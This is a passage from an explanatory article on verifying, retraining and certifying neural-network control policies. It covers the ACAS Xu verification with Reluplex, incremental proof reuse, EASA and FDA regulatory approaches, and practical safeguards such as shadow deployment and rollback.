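*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) showed that updates can also weaken resistance to tampering. An attacker may be able to fool the new network with a slightly altered version of an input that the old network would still have classified correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that researchers now also measure negative flips when they update language models. It cites work by Xie and colleagues, who first required training to keep the negative flip rate at or below a set limit, which could be zero. To make training practical, they then replaced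 this requirement with a penalty, which makes flips rarer but does not rule them out.

The same paper describes a safer kind of update, in which the answering model stays unchanged and the system learns only when to decline to answer. This can lose correct answers but cannot add new wrong ones. For a control policy, declining would mean handing over to a backup controller. The method works only if the backup is safe, and it cannot give the policy new skills.

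The size of the test also limits how low a flip rate engineers can demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 10,000 has got worse, they need about 30,000 test cases without a single flip, and those cases must resemble real use.

### What can be proved: the ACAS Xu networks

Some properties of a network can be proved for every input in a range. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a system designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn, or a strong left or right turn. Its designers first stored the scores for each advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes.

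Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angles that describe where it is and where it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six layers of 50 nodes and about 13,000 weights. The system picks the network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

A node can be on (passing on its total) or off (passing on zero). Once we know which nodes are on, the rest is simple arithmetic. But each added node doubles the number of combinations, so 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to proving things about larger networks.

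A network with two nodes shows how a proof avoids most of the combinations. Suppose a retrained delivery vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and calculates its braking score like this:

score = max(0, 80 − d) − 3 × max(0, d − 30)

The engineers want to prove that the score is above zero at every distance from 0 to 40 metres. The first node is on at all these distances, because 80 − d is never below 40. That leaves two cases:

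- Up to 30 metres, the second node is off. The score is 80 − d, which is at least 50.
- From 30 to 40 metres, the second node is on. The score is 170 − 4d, which is at least 10.

The proof covers every distance in the range, including values that no tester would try.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that does this for real networks. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the program solves the simple arithmetic first and checks whether a node is on or off only when it has to, so it can often skip many nodes. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools.

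The researchers used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which they tried it. Another was that if the other aircraft is far above or below and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network advises either a weak left turn or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which this was false.

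The engineers could then decide that an odd turn at a large vertical separation was harmless, as the Darlington teams did with some differences between the code and the tables. If they instead retrained the network to correct it, they would have to prove every other property again. Reluplex took more than a day to prove some properties for a single network and ran out of time on others.

### A proof about the network and a proof about the aircraft

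Proving that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in some region of inputs does not prove that two aircraft will not collide. The five numbers the network receives may be wrong because of sensor errors. A pilot or an autopilot also has to follow its advice, and the aircraft has to turn as quickly as the designers expected.

A turn made on the network's advice also changes the distance and angles that the network receives a moment later, and perhaps which of the 45 networks the system uses. Each proof covers one network at one instant, so a series of advised turns, each acceptable on its own, could still steer an aircraft back and forth until it ran out of room.

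The properties cover only parts of the system's job. People wrote them for situations in which the right answer is obvious. In harder situations, where a designer would most like a guarantee, nobody may know exactly which advice is correct. Smith's complaint about specifications therefore applies even more strongly to networks than to programs.

Proofs like the one above also use exact numbers, but an aircraft's computer rounds them, so a proof may not hold for the software as it runs. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to run faster, so its calculations could contain errors too.

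### Larger networks and altered weights

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests. In recent rounds, the best tools have settled nearly all the ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each.

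The problems in recent rounds have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to image classifiers with more than 100 million weights. For the large classifiers, the usual question is whether the answer stays the same when one particular picture is altered slightly. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. A proof for one picture of a runway doesn't cover the next picture, so solving these problems doesn't mean that engineers can prove a controller of that size safe.

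A controller with five inputs is much easier to verify, because a proof can cover whole regions of speed and distance. The difficulty therefore depends at least as much on the number of inputs, and how widely they can vary, as on the number of weights. The kind of proof that worked for ACAS Xu cannot verify a policy that flies from camera images.

After retraining, the engineers have to prove everything again, but they may be able to reuse the structure of the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool that saves the list of cases into which the verifier divided the problem, then starts the new proof from that list, dropping divisions that didn't help. On average, the tool was 3.8 times as fast as starting from scratch on ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers.

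This works in the braking example, where the engineers retrain the two-node network three times and check distances from 0 to 40 metres each time.

| Version | Score at 20 m/s | Cases needed | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, 80 − d) − 3 × max(0, d − 30) | 2 | 10 | Proved |
| A | max(0, 79 − d) − 3.1 × max(0, d − 30) | The same 2 | 8 | Proved |
| B | max(0, 78 − d) − 4 × max(0, d − 30) | The same 2 | −2 | Fails at 40 metres |
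| C | max(0, 35 − d) + max(0, d − 30) | 3 | 5 | Proved, with a new case |

For versions A and B, the engineers keep the two cases and redo the arithmetic. In version C the first node switches off at 35 metres, so the old split into cases no longer fits and they need a third. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses old proofs in a similar way, also finds that its tool can carry over few of the old results when a modification is large enough to change what the network essentially does.

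The method also requires the new network to have the same layout as the old one, so adding a layer means redoing every proof. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, losing reuse hardly matters any more, because the engineers can rerun every proof overnight, as the Darlington engineers did. Reuse helps most with larger networks, where each proof takes a lot of computation. Retraining meant to teach a policy something new is also the most likely to change the network too much for reuse.

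### The rules as they stand

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for trained components.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, guidance only | Machine learning that assists or cooperates with a human |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, then open to comments for three months | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
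| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a human |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in 2025 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning |

EASA's 2025 proposal is the closest of its documents to binding rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and wants to apply it first to the areas of aviation that the Act names. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it would not cover the many learned control policies trained that way. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA still had to answer the comments on the proposal and publish a second one for particular areas of aviation.

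EASA's latest concept paper (EASA, 2026) covers reinforcement learning. Applicants can use the concept papers to prepare for what EASA expects to ask for, but EASA described the 2024 issue as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay, summarises the opening chapters of the new draft. According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a trained system. Developers would instead have to describe precisely the conditions in which the system may operate, which the essay says EASA calls a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements.

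This proxy gives a certifier something to check, but much less than traceability does. A description of the conditions might cover speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and distances from 0 to 100 metres. The delivery vehicle that stopped braking at high speed would have been within those limits before and after its retraining.

The industry standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing it in a joint committee set up in 2019. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026, and in August 2025 it invited comments on a draft (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)).

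In 2024 the FAA published a non-binding roadmap for AI safety. The agency separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and proposes to deal with learned AI first. EASA's guidance has also focused on models that developers freeze before approval.

If all 6,000 aircraft in the earlier examples kept learning in flight, the fleet would soon have 6,000 versions of the policy instead of one, each with its own weights. Each version would gain about eight hours of experience a day and change before anybody could test it. An airline could not go back to the approved version without discarding everything the aircraft had learned. Engineers can get much of the benefit of learning in flight by recording flight data, retraining on the ground and releasing one new frozen version to the whole fleet.

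The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a product sold for both military and civilian use is not automatically exempt, as Mondaq's *When Commercial Drones Go To Work* explains. A test guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that systems change so quickly that evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early in development.

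### Approving the retraining in advance

The US medical regulator, the FDA, has gone further than the aviation authorities. Under guidance first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

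Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says that in such a plan the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their possible effects. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the changes as approved beforehand instead of authorised separately.

Suppose a company makes software that detects irregular heartbeats from a wristband. Its plan allows it to retrain the software once a year on recordings from newer wristbands. A new version must find at least 950 of 1,000 irregular heartbeats in a test set that the developers have never seen, and it may miss no more than five that the approved version found. The approved version found 950. The next version finds 960 but misses 12 that the approved version found. It fails, so the company keeps the old version even though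 the new one is better on average.

The company would need a new application to use the software on children or to detect another disease, because the plan doesn't cover those changes. The plan makes expected changes easy, as information hiding did at Darlington, but doesn't help with unexpected ones. The plan also resembles the Darlington proofs that covered a range of setpoints, except that the evidence for each new version comes from tests instead of a proof.

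An authority normally certifies a named version, but under this plan it accepts a procedure that will produce versions nobody has seen yet. The approval is therefore only as good as the tests in the plan, because each retraining can damage a behaviour they leave out and the new version can still pass.

Repeated attempts also weaken the tests. Suppose a version that is too dangerous has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such versions and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A company that studies the failures before retraining is also, in effect, training on the test. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

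Such plans would be harder to use for flight control. The wristband software can be tested on stored recordings because its answer doesn't change the heartbeat. A control policy's commands change the conditions it meets next, so engineers have to test it in a simulator or in the air, and a simulator usually contains its builders' mistaken assumptions. No practical set of tests could show that a policy meets aviation's target failure rate. A pre-approved plan for a policy that could destroy an aircraft would also need a runtime monitor or a proof.

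EASA includes change management and monitoring in service among the evidence that authorities should ask for, but describes nothing like the FDA's plans.

### What carries over

Engineers can still keep a baseline for a learned policy, but it has to contain more than the baseline for a written program. It includes the weights and the code that runs them, and engineers also need the training data, the settings and the training program if they want to find out later why the policy behaves as it does. They have to store the weights because they cannot count on recreating them. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

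Independent testing works well for control policies too, and may matter more for them than for written code, because reviewers cannot learn much by reading a policy's weights. The Air Force's nuclear cross-check team would be a good model because it keeps its methods from the developers. If developers never see the test cases, they cannot train the policy to pass them.

The testers can also compare two versions directly by running both on, say, a million recorded situations. If the outputs differed in 5% of them, the share Schaul and colleagues found for a single update late in training, an engineer who reviewed 200 differences a day would need 250 working days to get through all 50,000. A computer would have to sort them first, for example by picking out every case where the new command comes closer to a safety limit than the old one did. This comparison is the closest that retraining allows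 to an impact analysis, and it covers only recorded situations.

Staged release also works, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's method for growing a fleet does not depend on how the software was made. An operator can begin with a "shadow" stage, in which the old policy controls the vehicle while the new one calculates commands that are not carried out. According to mefby, EASA's latest draft would allow such operations as a way of gathering data. A shadow stage shows where the two policies disagree, but not where the new one would have taken the vehicle a minute later, because the old one is still steering. To learn that, the operator has to let the new policy drive, at first in a few vehicles and with a safety driver or a monitor.

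Going back to an earlier version should be easier for weights than for most software. All 45 ACAS Xu networks fit into less than three megabytes, so an aircraft could carry the old set alongside the new one and switch with a single command. But the switch is safe only if the rest of the system still suits the old policy. Engineers may since have fitted a different camera, or trained a second network on the new policy's behaviour, and would need to retest the old policy with those parts before relying on it. L103+ was a useful fallback on the A320 because it still suited most of the aircraft. The maker of a learned policy that retrains every month would have to retest at least one old version whenever the vehicle changes.
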